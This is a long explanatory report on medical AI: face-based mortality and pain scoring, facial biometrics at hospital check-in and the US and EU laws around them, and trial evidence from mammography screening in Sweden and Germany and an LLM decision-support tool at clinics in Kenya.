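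They linked 27,660 photographs from Herlev Hospital to national records of deaths. The patients' median age was 73, according to Sky News Arabia's *بصورة واحدة للوجه.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يقدر خطر الوفاة*. The team used a Cox model, a standard method for survival data, which has the form

$$h(t) = h_0(t) \times e^{s}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is a baseline rate of death that all patients share, and $s$ is the patient's score. A patient whose score is 1 higher has about 2.7 times the rate of death at every point in time. The score ranks patients by risk but does not give a date of death, although IT之家's *丹麦最新研究：只靠一张面部照片，AI 就有望帮患者预测死亡风险*, a Chinese technology report, said the model could estimate the time of death.

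The researchers trained the model on older photographs and tested it on newer ones. The area under the curve was 0.80 for deaths within three days and 0.77 for deaths within 30 days. The second figure means that in 23% of comparisons between a patient who died within 30 days and one who did not, the model ranked the survivor as at greater risk. The university says the model improved the classification of patients at risk of early death by 34% compared with the Early Warning Score. This figure measures how well patients were sorted by risk, not a reduction in deaths.

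Among patients whose vital signs looked reassuring, the odds of dying within 30 days were about 13 times as high in the quarter with the highest face scores as in the quarter with the lowest. What this means for one patient depends on the death rate in the lowest quarter. If that rate were 0.5%, about 6% of the highest quarter would die within 30 days and 94% would survive. A difference of that size would help a nurse decide whom to check more often, but the score would be a very poor basis for telling a family what to expect.

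*ИИ научился оценивать риск ранней смерти по одной фотографии лица*, a Russian report, summarizes an earlier preprint with other comparisons. In that preprint, the face score separated patients by mortality better than triage level, vital signs, blood chemistry or age estimated from the face. Patients with both an urgent triage level and a face score in the top quarter were 60 times as likely to die within 30 days as the lowest-risk group, while triage alone gave a sixfold difference. The 60-fold figure compares the two ends of the range, and most patients fall between them.

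In *Development and validation of prognostic machine learning models*, researchers at Hvidovre, another Copenhagen hospital, used routine blood tests from 48,841 emergency admissions to predict deaths within 3 to 365 days. Their areas under the curve, between 0.85 and 0.93, were higher than the face model's. But the two studies had different patients, and the Hvidovre team split its data at random instead of testing on later patients, which is usually an easier test, so the figures don't show which method is better. They do suggest that a photograph should supplement a good blood-test model. Combining the photograph with blood tests and vital signs also improved the ranking in the Danish face study.

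A bigger problem is when staff took the pictures. New Atlas reports that fewer than one in ten were taken on the first day, and that the average photograph was taken about six days after admission. Patients still in hospital on day six have been treated, and some may have got worse, so their faces may look different from those of patients arriving at triage. Staff also took some of the pictures because the patients could not say who they were, and such patients are often confused or unconscious. The model's accuracy at triage will remain unknown until someone tests it on photographs taken on arrival.

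Nobody knows exactly which features the model uses, but covering the eyes reduced its accuracy the most, which fits earlier research on how sick people look. *Quantification of facial cues for acute illness* (Cramer, Cox and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 studies and found 35 cues. Closed eyes, pale lips and a drooping mouth were among the most frequent. One of the studies found that patients whose eyes were less open on admission had more severe organ failure. If the Danish model is partly detecting closed eyes, it may be detecting drowsiness, which the Early Warning Score already includes in a cruder form. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by comparing only patients who were fully awake.

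Heckenbach and colleagues intend the score to supplement the physician's assessment, perhaps by prompting closer monitoring or another test. They say it is not yet ready for clinical use.

### Pain in people who cannot describe it

The best way to find out whether someone is in pain is to ask. Asking doesn't work with newborns, sedated patients and many people with advanced dementia, so their pain often goes untreated. Nurses therefore watch these patients' faces, and psychologists have developed ways to score facial movements.

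The usual starting point is the Facial Action Coding System, which divides expressions into small muscle movements called action units. Prkachin and Solomon (2008) combined the units most closely linked to pain into one score:

$$\text{pain} = \text{brow lowering} + \max(\text{cheek raising}, \text{lid tightening}) + \max(\text{nose wrinkling}, \text{upper lip raising}) + \text{eye closure}$$

Each movement gets an intensity from 0 to 5, except eye closure, which is 0 or 1. Suppose a man lowers his brow at intensity 3, raises his cheeks at 2, tightens his lids at 4, wrinkles his nose at 1, raises his lip at 2 and shuts his eyes. His score is 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10, out of 16. Software can locate the brows, lids and lips in every frame of a video and estimate these intensities.

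PainChek, an Australian phone app, uses a simpler scheme. It films the face briefly and checks whether each of nine movements is present. The carer then answers 33 yes-or-no questions about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body, such as whether they are moaning or guarding a limb. The app adds up all 42 items. A total of 7 to 11 counts as mild pain, 12 to 15 as moderate and 16 or more as severe. A person who showed all nine facial movements and nothing else would score 9, which is mild. The carer's answers therefore make up most of the possible score, and the camera alone cannot produce a result above mild pain.

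In early studies by the app's developers in Australian care homes, its scores correlated closely (about 0.9) with the Abbey Pain Scale, a paper form for people with dementia. But the Abbey scale also depends on an observer's impression, so the agreement shows that the app can replace the form but leaves open how well either one captures what the person feels. A pained expression can also have different causes. A study of chest pain in the review by Cramer and colleagues linked a lowered brow and pressed or parted lips to heart attacks, so a high pain score should lead to an examination, not just a painkiller.

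PainChek has been registered as a medical device in Australia and has carried the European CE mark since 2017. Care homes, mainly in Australia and Britain, use it routinely, but hospitals use it much less. It is an assistive system, because the carer completes the assessment and decides what to do. Face software is also harder to use on the people PainChek serves. *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* (Taati et al., 2019) found that programs for locating facial landmarks did worse on older adults with dementia than on those without it. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face so much that severe pain hardly shows.

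### What else could the score be measuring?

A model can predict illness or death from a photograph using any pattern that correlates with the outcome, whether or not that pattern is biological.

Light and camera settings are the simplest alternative explanation for a model's results, and researchers often control them. *Deep-learning analysis suggests a facial image signal associated with low muscle mass* used trained staff, a uniform background and neutral expressions. *A Facial Foundation Model for Clinical Biomarker Prediction and Real‐World Mobile Deployment*, which covers 62 clinical measurements, excluded blurry images and predicted only from frontal ones. Many pictures taken on a busy ward are blurred, tilted or badly lit. If staff also tend to photograph the sickest patients in bed and the others in a chair, a model can learn to predict illness from the pillow in the picture.

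Skin tone matters more here than in the shape-based analysis of syndromes, because paleness is one of the most common signs of acute illness. Paleness is harder to see on dark skin, and a camera's colour correction can create or remove it. Only one of the 13 studies that Cramer and colleagues reviewed included people of mixed ethnicity. The rest had only white participants or did not address ethnicity. The Danish model also uses skin colour, and a check across skin tones is planned but not yet done, according to IT之家. Average accuracy measured in a mostly white population could hide much lower accuracy for everyone else.

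Poverty is harder to rule out. Smoking, outdoor work, poor sleep and missing teeth all make a face look older and are more common among poor people, who also die earlier. A model could therefore predict survival quite well by detecting hardship. The adjustments Mass General Brigham lists for FaceAge (age, sex and type of cancer) would not remove this effect. The prediction might still be correct, but it would do harm if an oncologist took a high FaceAge to mean that a patient was too frail for strong chemotherapy, when she looked older because she had spent thirty years working in the sun.

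Small samples add to the uncertainty. *Development of an anemia detection model in emergency departments* used pictures of the lips from 317 patients in Beijing. Only 28 had the most severe anaemia, but they supplied 667 of the images, about 24 each. Many pictures of the same few people do not show how the condition looks in others. About two-thirds of the patients had haemoglobin at or below 9 grams per decilitre, a level well into anaemia. Far fewer patients in an ordinary emergency department are that anaemic, so a smaller share of the warnings there would be correct.

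*FaceTTD*, a model that uses portraits to predict how long a person has left to live, shows how much accuracy can fall on unfamiliar data. Its developers trained it on pictures from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. It explained 67% of the variation in time to death on similar pictures, but between 12% and 25% on other data.

Even an accurate death-risk score could change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital gives high scores to 100 patients, 30 of whom would die with full treatment. After seeing the scores, physicians decide against intensive care for 50 of them, and the risk of death in that half rises from 30% to 50%. Then 25 die in that half and 15 in the other, for a total of 40 instead of 30. The hospital's records would make the score look more accurate than before, and a new model trained on those records would give similar faces even higher scores. FaceAge's developers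 propose using it to support end-of-life decisions, where this danger is greatest. The Danish researchers' suggestion of extra monitoring is safer, since a false alarm then takes up some of a nurse's time. A hospital could measure the effect by randomly choosing which physicians see the score and comparing patient survival between the two groups.

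## Can patients refuse to have their faces scanned, and what does the law protect?

Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, introduced face scans at check-in in 2026. It uses CLEAR1, an identity platform from CLEAR, a company best known for speeding travellers through American airports. When CLEAR (2026) announced the deal in February, it said Mount Sinai had seven hospitals and more than 400 outpatient sites.

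To enrol, a patient takes a selfie and scans a government-issued identity document. The software checks that the face is live, that it matches the picture on the document and that the document is genuine. According to Hoodline's *Mount Sinai Puts Your Face On File At Hospitals Across NYC* (2026), an AI-assisted local report, the software also checks the person against other data sources. This process is face verification (1:1), and on later visits it requires only a selfie.

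Biometric Update's *Clear brings biometric identity checks to Mount Sinai hospitals amid privacy scrutiny* reported in March that Mount Sinai had declined to describe exactly how patients would enrol at launch. It was therefore unclear when patients would learn that they could refuse, and what the receptionist would offer them instead.

Later accounts only partly answer whether patients can refuse. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Frictionless access is healthcare’s next front door*, Mount Sinai describes CLEAR as "an option, not a requirement" and says patients can still register in the traditional way. But Mobile ID World's *CLEAR Brings Selfie-Based Check-In to Mount Sinai Ambulatory and Urgent Care Sites* describes the selfie as part of routine check-in at all of those sites, through the patient portal MyChart. Both can be true if the scan is the default and patients may decline it, but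 patients may not know they can decline unless someone tells them.

### A photograph in one record, or an identity that travels

Hospitals have a good safety reason to keep patients' photographs on file. A physician with two records open can easily type an order into the wrong one, and a picture at the top of the screen gives her a chance to notice. Biometric Update cites research linking such pictures to fewer wrong-patient orders. But the physician only needs to look at an ordinary photograph, which doesn't require a template, a liveness check or an outside company.

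Adrian Gropper, a physician and privacy advocate, told Biometric Update that a photograph is a tolerable safety tool if it stays inside one health system. He objects to centralized biometrics that follow a patient between organisations because they increase the risk of hacking and misuse and are hard to undo.

Mount Sinai describes its project as a "single, interoperable identity" across its sites, which is narrower than what Gropper fears. But its vendor, CLEAR, serves more than 50 American health systems, by Mount Sinai's count, as well as airports and stadiums. In March CLEAR (2026) announced a partnership with Ochsner Health, which has 47 hospitals in the South, and put its membership at over 39 million. CLEAR may be able to recognise the same woman at an airport and at two hospitals, though none of this shows that one hospital can see another's records through the company. A log of her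 check-ins at a fertility or cancer clinic reveals something about her health even if it contains no diagnosis.

A portable digital identity could reduce duplicate records and save patients from proving who they are at every new clinic. It would not help an unconscious patient who arrives without papers, because she cannot take a selfie or tell staff which account to check.

### Must a patient agree first?

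William Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, told Biometric Update that identity checks feel less voluntary to people who are sick, scared or in a hurry to be seen. Immigrants may have another reason to be afraid. In a survey by KFF and the *New York Times*, 48% of likely undocumented immigrants said they or a relative had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of immigration concerns. The survey did not measure the effect of face scans, but it shows how many people might stay away if they thought a hospital was collecting data for the government.

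The main American health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), does not require a hospital to get a patient's consent before scanning their face to confirm their identity. A hospital may use patient information for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking, and confirming who has arrived clearly falls within those purposes. Face images and biometric identifiers count as protected health information when the hospital links them to medical records, so it must secure them and limit how it shares them.

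Illinois has the best-known American biometric law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company must tell people in writing what it collects and why, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. But the act excludes "information captured from a patient in a health care setting" and information collected for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA. A patient scanned at an Illinois hospital's front desk is therefore very unlikely to win a case under the act.

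The Illinois Supreme Court considered the second exclusion in *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* in 2023. Nurses who had to scan their fingerprints to open medication cabinets had sued, arguing that the exclusion applied only to patients' data because HIPAA is about patients. The court held that the exclusion depends on the purpose of the scan, not on who is scanned, and that dispensing drugs to patients was a health-care purpose. It added that scanning hospital workers for an unrelated purpose could still fall under the act.

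Courts have also interpreted "patient" broadly. In 2023 a federal judge dismissed a case over Christian Dior's virtual try-on tool for sunglasses, reasoning that sunglasses protect the eyes. In *Marino v. Gunnar Optiks* (2024), an Illinois appeals court applied the exclusion to non-prescription glasses. If someone shopping for glasses at home is a patient in a health care setting, a person at a hospital kiosk surely is too. A visitor scanned by a door camera has a better argument that the exclusion does not apply, because she is not receiving care.

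New York State came close to passing a similar law. Its Senate approved a biometric privacy bill by 41 votes to 20 on 3 June 2026, but LegiScan's *NY S01422* lists the bill as having died after it reached the Assembly. The Senate had also passed an earlier version 43–18 in 2024, but the Assembly's bill did not advance, according to Privacy Daily's *NY Biometric Privacy Bills Advance; Age-Verification Legislation Fails* (2025). The latest bill, the New York State Senate's *Biometric Identifier Privacy Act* (2025), required informed written consent and did not accept a general user agreement as consent. It also excluded data for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA, in almost the same words as Illinois's law, so Mount Sinai's patients would probably have gained little at check-in if it had passed.

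New York City's existing rules mainly cover shops, entertainment venues and places that serve food and drink. They require businesses to post a sign, as Our Town Downtown's *Council Push to Ban Biometric Data Collection by Stores, Landlords Underway* explains. A bill before the City Council would ban any place open to the public from using biometrics to verify or identify customers, even those who consent. Biometric Update's *IBIA urges New York City to preserve opt-in biometric authentication* notes that the ban could cover healthcare providers, because the bill exempts health data only from its security rules. The IBIA, the biometrics industry's association, warned that the ban could stop hospitals from using patient identification systems that prevent medical errors.

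The campaign's main target is Madison Square Garden, not a hospital, because its owner used face recognition to keep out lawyers from firms that were suing the company. By August, 26 of the 51 council members had endorsed the bill (Guerrero, 2026, *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*). *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reported later that month that the mayor's administration also backed it. *NYC Council Introduction 213* (intro.nyc, 2026) lists the bill as laid over in committee. The state bill would have left most face-scan check-ins at hospitals alone, while the city bill might forbid them. Neither would guarantee hospital patients the choice to accept or decline a face scan, which Mount Sinai says it offers.

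The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts from the opposite position to HIPAA. It prohibits organisations from processing health data, or biometric data used to identify someone, unless a listed exception applies. A photograph counts as biometric data only once software has processed it in a way that can identify a person. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers processing that is necessary to provide health care, so a hospital does not always need consent. To use that exception, the hospital must show that the scan is necessary, which is difficult if a wristband or an identity card would be enough.

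### Can she check in some other way?

Every hospital needs another way to identify patients, because the software will fail for some people who are willing to use it. CLEAR reports a 93% success rate at Ochsner for patients recovering their online accounts. This is the company's own figure and covers a different task, but a similar rate at check-in would leave seven in every hundred patients needing a receptionist.

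American law does not clearly guarantee an alternative for patients who refuse a face scan. HIPAA contains no such guarantee. The failed New York bill would have barred companies from requiring biometrics for a service unless they were strictly necessary, and from giving worse service to people who refused, but it mostly did not cover hospital check-ins. Emergency patients are in a stronger position because the federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act requires hospitals that take Medicare and have an emergency department to examine anyone who comes there for care and to stabilise an emergency condition.

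In Europe, consent is valid only if the person can refuse without being disadvantaged. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidelines on video devices that an organisation relying on consent for biometrics must offer an alternative without restrictions or extra cost. Under that rule, a hospital would struggle to defend a face-scan lane with no wait if patients who refused the scan had to queue for forty minutes at a desk.

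No well-known regulatory decision penalises a hospital or clinic for scanning faces. The nearest cases involve staff. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the public health authority in Enna, Sicily, €30,000 for recording staff attendance with fingerprints without an adequate legal basis. In 2024 the British regulator ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. Serco had not shown why cards or fobs would not work, or offered staff a clear way to opt out. The regulator also said that staff were unlikely to feel able to refuse because of the imbalance of power between employer and employee. A patient in pain at a reception desk may find it at least as hard to refuse.

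### Who may receive the data?

HIPAA lets a hospital share patient information with a contractor that works on its behalf if the contract requires the contractor to protect it. A company holding face data for Mount Sinai would come under HIPAA as such a contractor. The rules are less clear for a patient who already has a CLEAR account from the airport. She gave CLEAR her face data under its own membership terms, and HIPAA does not generally cover what people give a company directly as consumers. Which rules apply to each copy of her data depends on the contracts. CLEAR says it does not sell biometric or sensitive personal data.

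Police and other authorities can also obtain data, because HIPAA permits a hospital to hand over information in response to a court order, a warrant, or some kinds of subpoena or administrative request. Guerrero reports that campaigners in New York fear face data collected by businesses will reach Immigration and Customs Enforcement or hackers. A hospital's promise to keep its records separate from law enforcement cannot override a valid warrant, so the hospital protects patients more reliably by not keeping the data.

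Data can also leave a hospital through ordinary web software. Mount Sinai agreed to pay more than $5.2 million to settle a class action alleging that tracking tools in its MyChart portal passed patient information to Facebook between 2020 and 2023, according to teiss' *Mount Sinai to pay $5.2 million in class action settlement*. The case did not involve faces, but patients now check in with CLEAR through MyChart, so they have some reason to ask for more detail than a general assurance of privacy.

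### Can a patient have the scan deleted?

HIPAA gives patients the right to see their records and ask for corrections, but not to have them deleted. State laws also require hospitals to keep medical records for years. A face template used only at reception does not have to be part of the medical record, and a hospital could delete it on request, but HIPAA does not require it to.

The Illinois act requires companies to destroy biometric data once the purpose for collecting it is fulfilled, or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever is sooner. The failed New York bill was stricter and would have set limits of 60 days after the data stopped being necessary or one year after the last contact. Neither covers most patients' scans, because both have health-care exclusions. Under the GDPR, a patient who agreed to a face scan can withdraw her consent at any time. The hospital must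 then delete the template unless it has another legal ground for keeping it, but it can keep the notes on her treatment.

Deletion also has to cover every copy. If the hospital erases a patient's face template but her account with the vendor stays open, the vendor may still have her facial data.

### Why a face is harder to replace than a password

Shahana Hanif, the council member sponsoring the city bill, told a hearing that people cannot cancel their faces as they can a credit card. The reason is partly mathematical. A website can store a hash instead of the password itself. The hash is the result of a one-way calculation, and it changes completely if a single character of the password changes. Ordinary hashing doesn't work for faces, because two photographs of one person never produce exactly the same numbers. The system has to store those numbers, called a template, in a form it can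 use to measure how closely a new photograph matches.

A leaked face template is harder to replace than a password, because a new template from the same face and software has to resemble the stolen one for the system to recognise the patient. A thief with access to the software could identify patients by comparing the stolen templates with pictures from social media. Researchers have also reconstructed recognisable faces from templates. Switching to different software makes the old templates useless for direct comparison with new ones, but a reconstructed picture could still be used. Liveness checks make it harder to log in with such a picture, but they don't stop a thief from using the template to identify somebody.

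One partial remedy is to scramble the templates with a secret that the hospital can change. Suppose it applies the same secret rotation $R$ to every vector before storing it. Rotation changes the numbers but not the angles between vectors, so for any two faces $a$ and $b$

$$(Ra) \cdot (Rb) = a \cdot b$$

A quarter turn changes (3, 4) and (4, 3) into (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), and their similarity is still 0.96. If someone steals the rotated templates, the hospital picks a new rotation and the stolen templates stop matching. This protection fails if the thief also steals the rotation $R$, or has enough of the original templates to calculate it. Practical schemes are more complicated, but they also depend on keeping something secret.

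It also matters where the templates are stored. In a 2024 opinion on face recognition for airport passengers, the European Data Protection Board accepted only designs in which the traveller holds either the template or the sole key to it. A hospital could do the same by keeping the template on the patient's phone, so that a thief who broke into the hospital's servers could not steal every patient's template at once.

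### Cameras that search a crowd or look for emotion

The EU's AI Act, which applies alongside the GDPR, is stricter about systems that people may not notice than about a tablet that a patient knowingly looks into. Its list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, but excludes systems used only for verification. A hospital camera that checks every visitor against a list of banned people would count as remote identification. Once the high-risk rules apply, two competent people will generally have to confirm a match separately before staff can act on it. A nurse's bedside photograph of an unconscious patient is harder to classify, because the patient takes no active part but the camera is right next to her.

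To find one banned person, a watchlist camera has to make a face template of everyone who walks in. Under the GDPR, the hospital needs a legal ground for processing each person's template.

The AI Act has banned software that infers emotions from faces or other biometric data in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A hospital is a workplace, so it may not use a camera to judge its nurses' moods. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the medical exception covers only therapeutic uses, not general monitoring of staff for stress or burnout. The ban does not cover patients as such, but emotion recognition on them is a high-risk use, and the hospital has to tell them about it.

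The act separates emotions such as sadness and anger from physical states such as pain and fatigue. Its emotion rules therefore don't cover an app that scores pain from the face, though the app must still meet the requirements for medical devices. It is less clear whether the rules cover an app that checks for depression. Low mood is a feeling, but depression is also an illness, and the software may rely on the same drooping mouth to detect either one.

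## Where is diagnostic AI used in patient care, and has it improved outcomes?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. The list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the vendor IntuitionLabs. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives a similar figure. Most of the growth is recent. The FDA authorised fewer than two such devices a year on average between 1995 and 2014, compared with 331 in 2025, a record according to MedTech Dive.

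About three-quarters of FDA-authorized AI medical devices are for radiology. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release about a study by the company's founder, radiologist Pouyan Golshani, counts 1,094 radiology entries among the 1,430 authorizations through 2025. Radiology, cardiology and neurology together make up 90.6%. Pathology has nine entries, obstetrics and gynaecology has four, and psychiatry has none. Golshani suggests radiology leads because it already had digital images, common file formats and systems for sending scans to the person who reads them, but his study did not test that explanation.

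The FDA's list of authorised AI devices is incomplete. The agency compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the devices' public summaries, and the list leaves out software that does not count as a device.

### Authorised, bought and used

An entry on the list means that a company is allowed to sell a product, which could have no customers or run in hundreds of hospitals.

The US government's health IT office reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) that 71% of nonfederal acute care hospitals in the US had predictive AI connected to their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. This included 86% of hospitals in larger systems and 37% of independent ones. The 71% is not the share of hospitals with diagnostic AI, because some of the models may predict missed appointments rather than illness, and the survey leaves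 out imaging software that runs outside the records system. The survey also counts a hospital with one model the same as a hospital with fifty.

Clinicians may also ignore software their employer has bought. At 12 German breast screening sites with the same program, at least one of the two radiologists used it for 56% of the women, and both used it for only 23%. In 2024, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, gave its staff an LLM tool they could open with a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Those figures come from two of the studies below, which are among the few to follow diagnostic AI in ordinary care.

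### Sweden: one radiologist or two

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used a program called Transpara to decide which women's scans needed a second radiologist. Transpara gave each woman's scans a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on the images, but radiologists decided which women to recall for more tests.

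This cut the number of readings by 44%, from 2 per woman to an average of about 1.12. If every woman had either one or two readers, roughly one in eight had two.

The danger is that the single reader misses something a second would have caught. Researchers check for this by counting interval cancers, which physicians diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022 and followed them for two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

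| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the trial's result as "fewer missed cancer cases", which is stronger than the evidence. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial aimed only to show that the AI method was at most 20% worse, and it narrowly did. I think this is good evidence that Sweden can avoid nearly half of the readings without missing many more cancers, but weak evidence that it will miss fewer.

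The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%). About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women that radiologists found at screening. The rest comes from a drop in interval cancers of only 0.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. About 1.2 of the extra cancers per 1,000 would therefore have come to light at a later screening, or never. Diagnosing a cancer that would never have troubled the woman is called overdiagnosis. It raises measured sensitivity just as a useful diagnosis does, but she goes through treatment and gains nothing from it.

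The expert panel thinks the extra cancers are mostly a real benefit, because the majority were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, though slow-growing tumours can also fit this description. Gommers and colleagues also report fewer large tumours among the interval cancers in the AI group (38 against 48), but without a statistical test of the difference. The next screening rounds should help to settle whether the extra detections are a benefit. If the software finds dangerous cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer advanced ones later. The published results do not include deaths from breast cancer.

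### Germany: radiologists choose when to use it

Germany's PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI software.

Two radiologists read every scan, whether or not they used AI. If either found it suspicious, a group of radiologists met to decide whether to recall the woman. The software tagged scans it classified as clearly normal. It also issued an alert when a radiologist called a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

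After adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group than in the comparison group (6.7 against 5.7 per 1,000 women), and recall rates were similar (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). The adjustment matters a great deal, because the unadjusted detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had more recalls, at 44.5 against 38.4.

The groups differed because radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the software. The software would have tagged 59.4% of scans in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the comparison group, so the comparison group had a larger share of difficult scans. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the results by who read the scan and what the software predicted. They also applied their method to a placebo, where no effect should appear, and found almost none. MASAI did not need a correction like this,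 but this one looks reasonable to me.

PRAIM gives more detail on how the software helped. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all those in the AI group. Radiologists found 20 cancers in scans the software had tagged as normal. The team calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls 15% lower. No site tried this, and without data on interval cancers the study cannot show how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed.

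Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry here than in Sweden. About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not left the milk duct and may never do so. Invasive cancers increased by 7.8%, which could be due to chance.

### Kenya: a language model checks the notes

An LLM's effect on patients is much harder to measure than that of mammography software, because an LLM can comment on almost any consultation, while mammography software looks for one disease in one kind of image. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tried to measure this effect in a randomised trial at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). These are primary care clinics, not hospitals, and most patients are treated by clinical officers with a three-year diploma rather than by physicians.

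The AI Consult tool sends a clinical officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes a section such as the history or diagnosis. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow mark offers advice the officer can open. For a serious concern, a red warning appears on screen. The officer makes every decision and can ignore the advice.

The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without. Randomising patients instead would have let officers apply what they had learned from the tool to patients in the comparison group. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and family physicians then decided which patients had a treatment failure. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. Treatment failure included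 coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital visit, a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of physicians giving a better rating to the diagnosis, the treatment plan or the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI. Patient outcomes were similar with and without it. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without.

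After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. Both results can be correct because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 AI patients and 24 others, while another had 90 and 585. For example, AI could lower the failure rate from 4% to 3% at one of two clinics and from 1% to 0.75% at the other. If 80% of the AI patients and 30% of the others went to the first clinic, the overall failure rate would still be higher with AI, at 2.55% compared with 1.9%. The adjustment removes this distortion, and the estimate favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. But the confidence interval for the adjusted result runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

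It was also too small to detect a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to ask of any tool. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

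With rates of 2% and 1.55%, close to the adjusted estimate, this gives over 13,000 patients per group. The trial's planners multiplied by 1.5 because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Doing the same here gives a total of about 40,000 patients, four times as many as took part. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial measuring hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer, would need more than 100,000.

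### Fewer errors, similar patients

The results of an earlier study at Penda seem much more favourable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Several of the study's authors worked for OpenAI. In the later trial, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

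Both studies found better records and no clear change in patient outcomes, so they agree more than their headlines suggest. In the earlier study, researchers also telephoned patients, and 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effect sizes are also compatible. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, or about 55 per 1,000. The trial's best estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Both would be right if about one in eleven of the prevented errors would otherwise have led to treatment failure within two weeks. That seems plausible for clinics where most patients have infections, many of which clear up even after a wrong diagnosis.

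Care may also have improved less than the notes suggest, because the tool points out gaps in the notes and lets officers copy in its suggestions, which can improve a record without changing the treatment. The trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use for fever or in how often officers started treatment for high blood pressure.

The officers did not always follow good advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 195 of the 1,000 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. The tool might have had a larger effect if staff had followed it more often.

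The comparison group may also have been unusually good. Penda introduced an earlier version of the tool in 2024, so some officers without AI in the trial had probably already learned from it. In the first study, the share of visits with an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35% among officers using the tool, which suggests they learned to avoid the mistakes. A newer model than GPT-4o might also give better advice.

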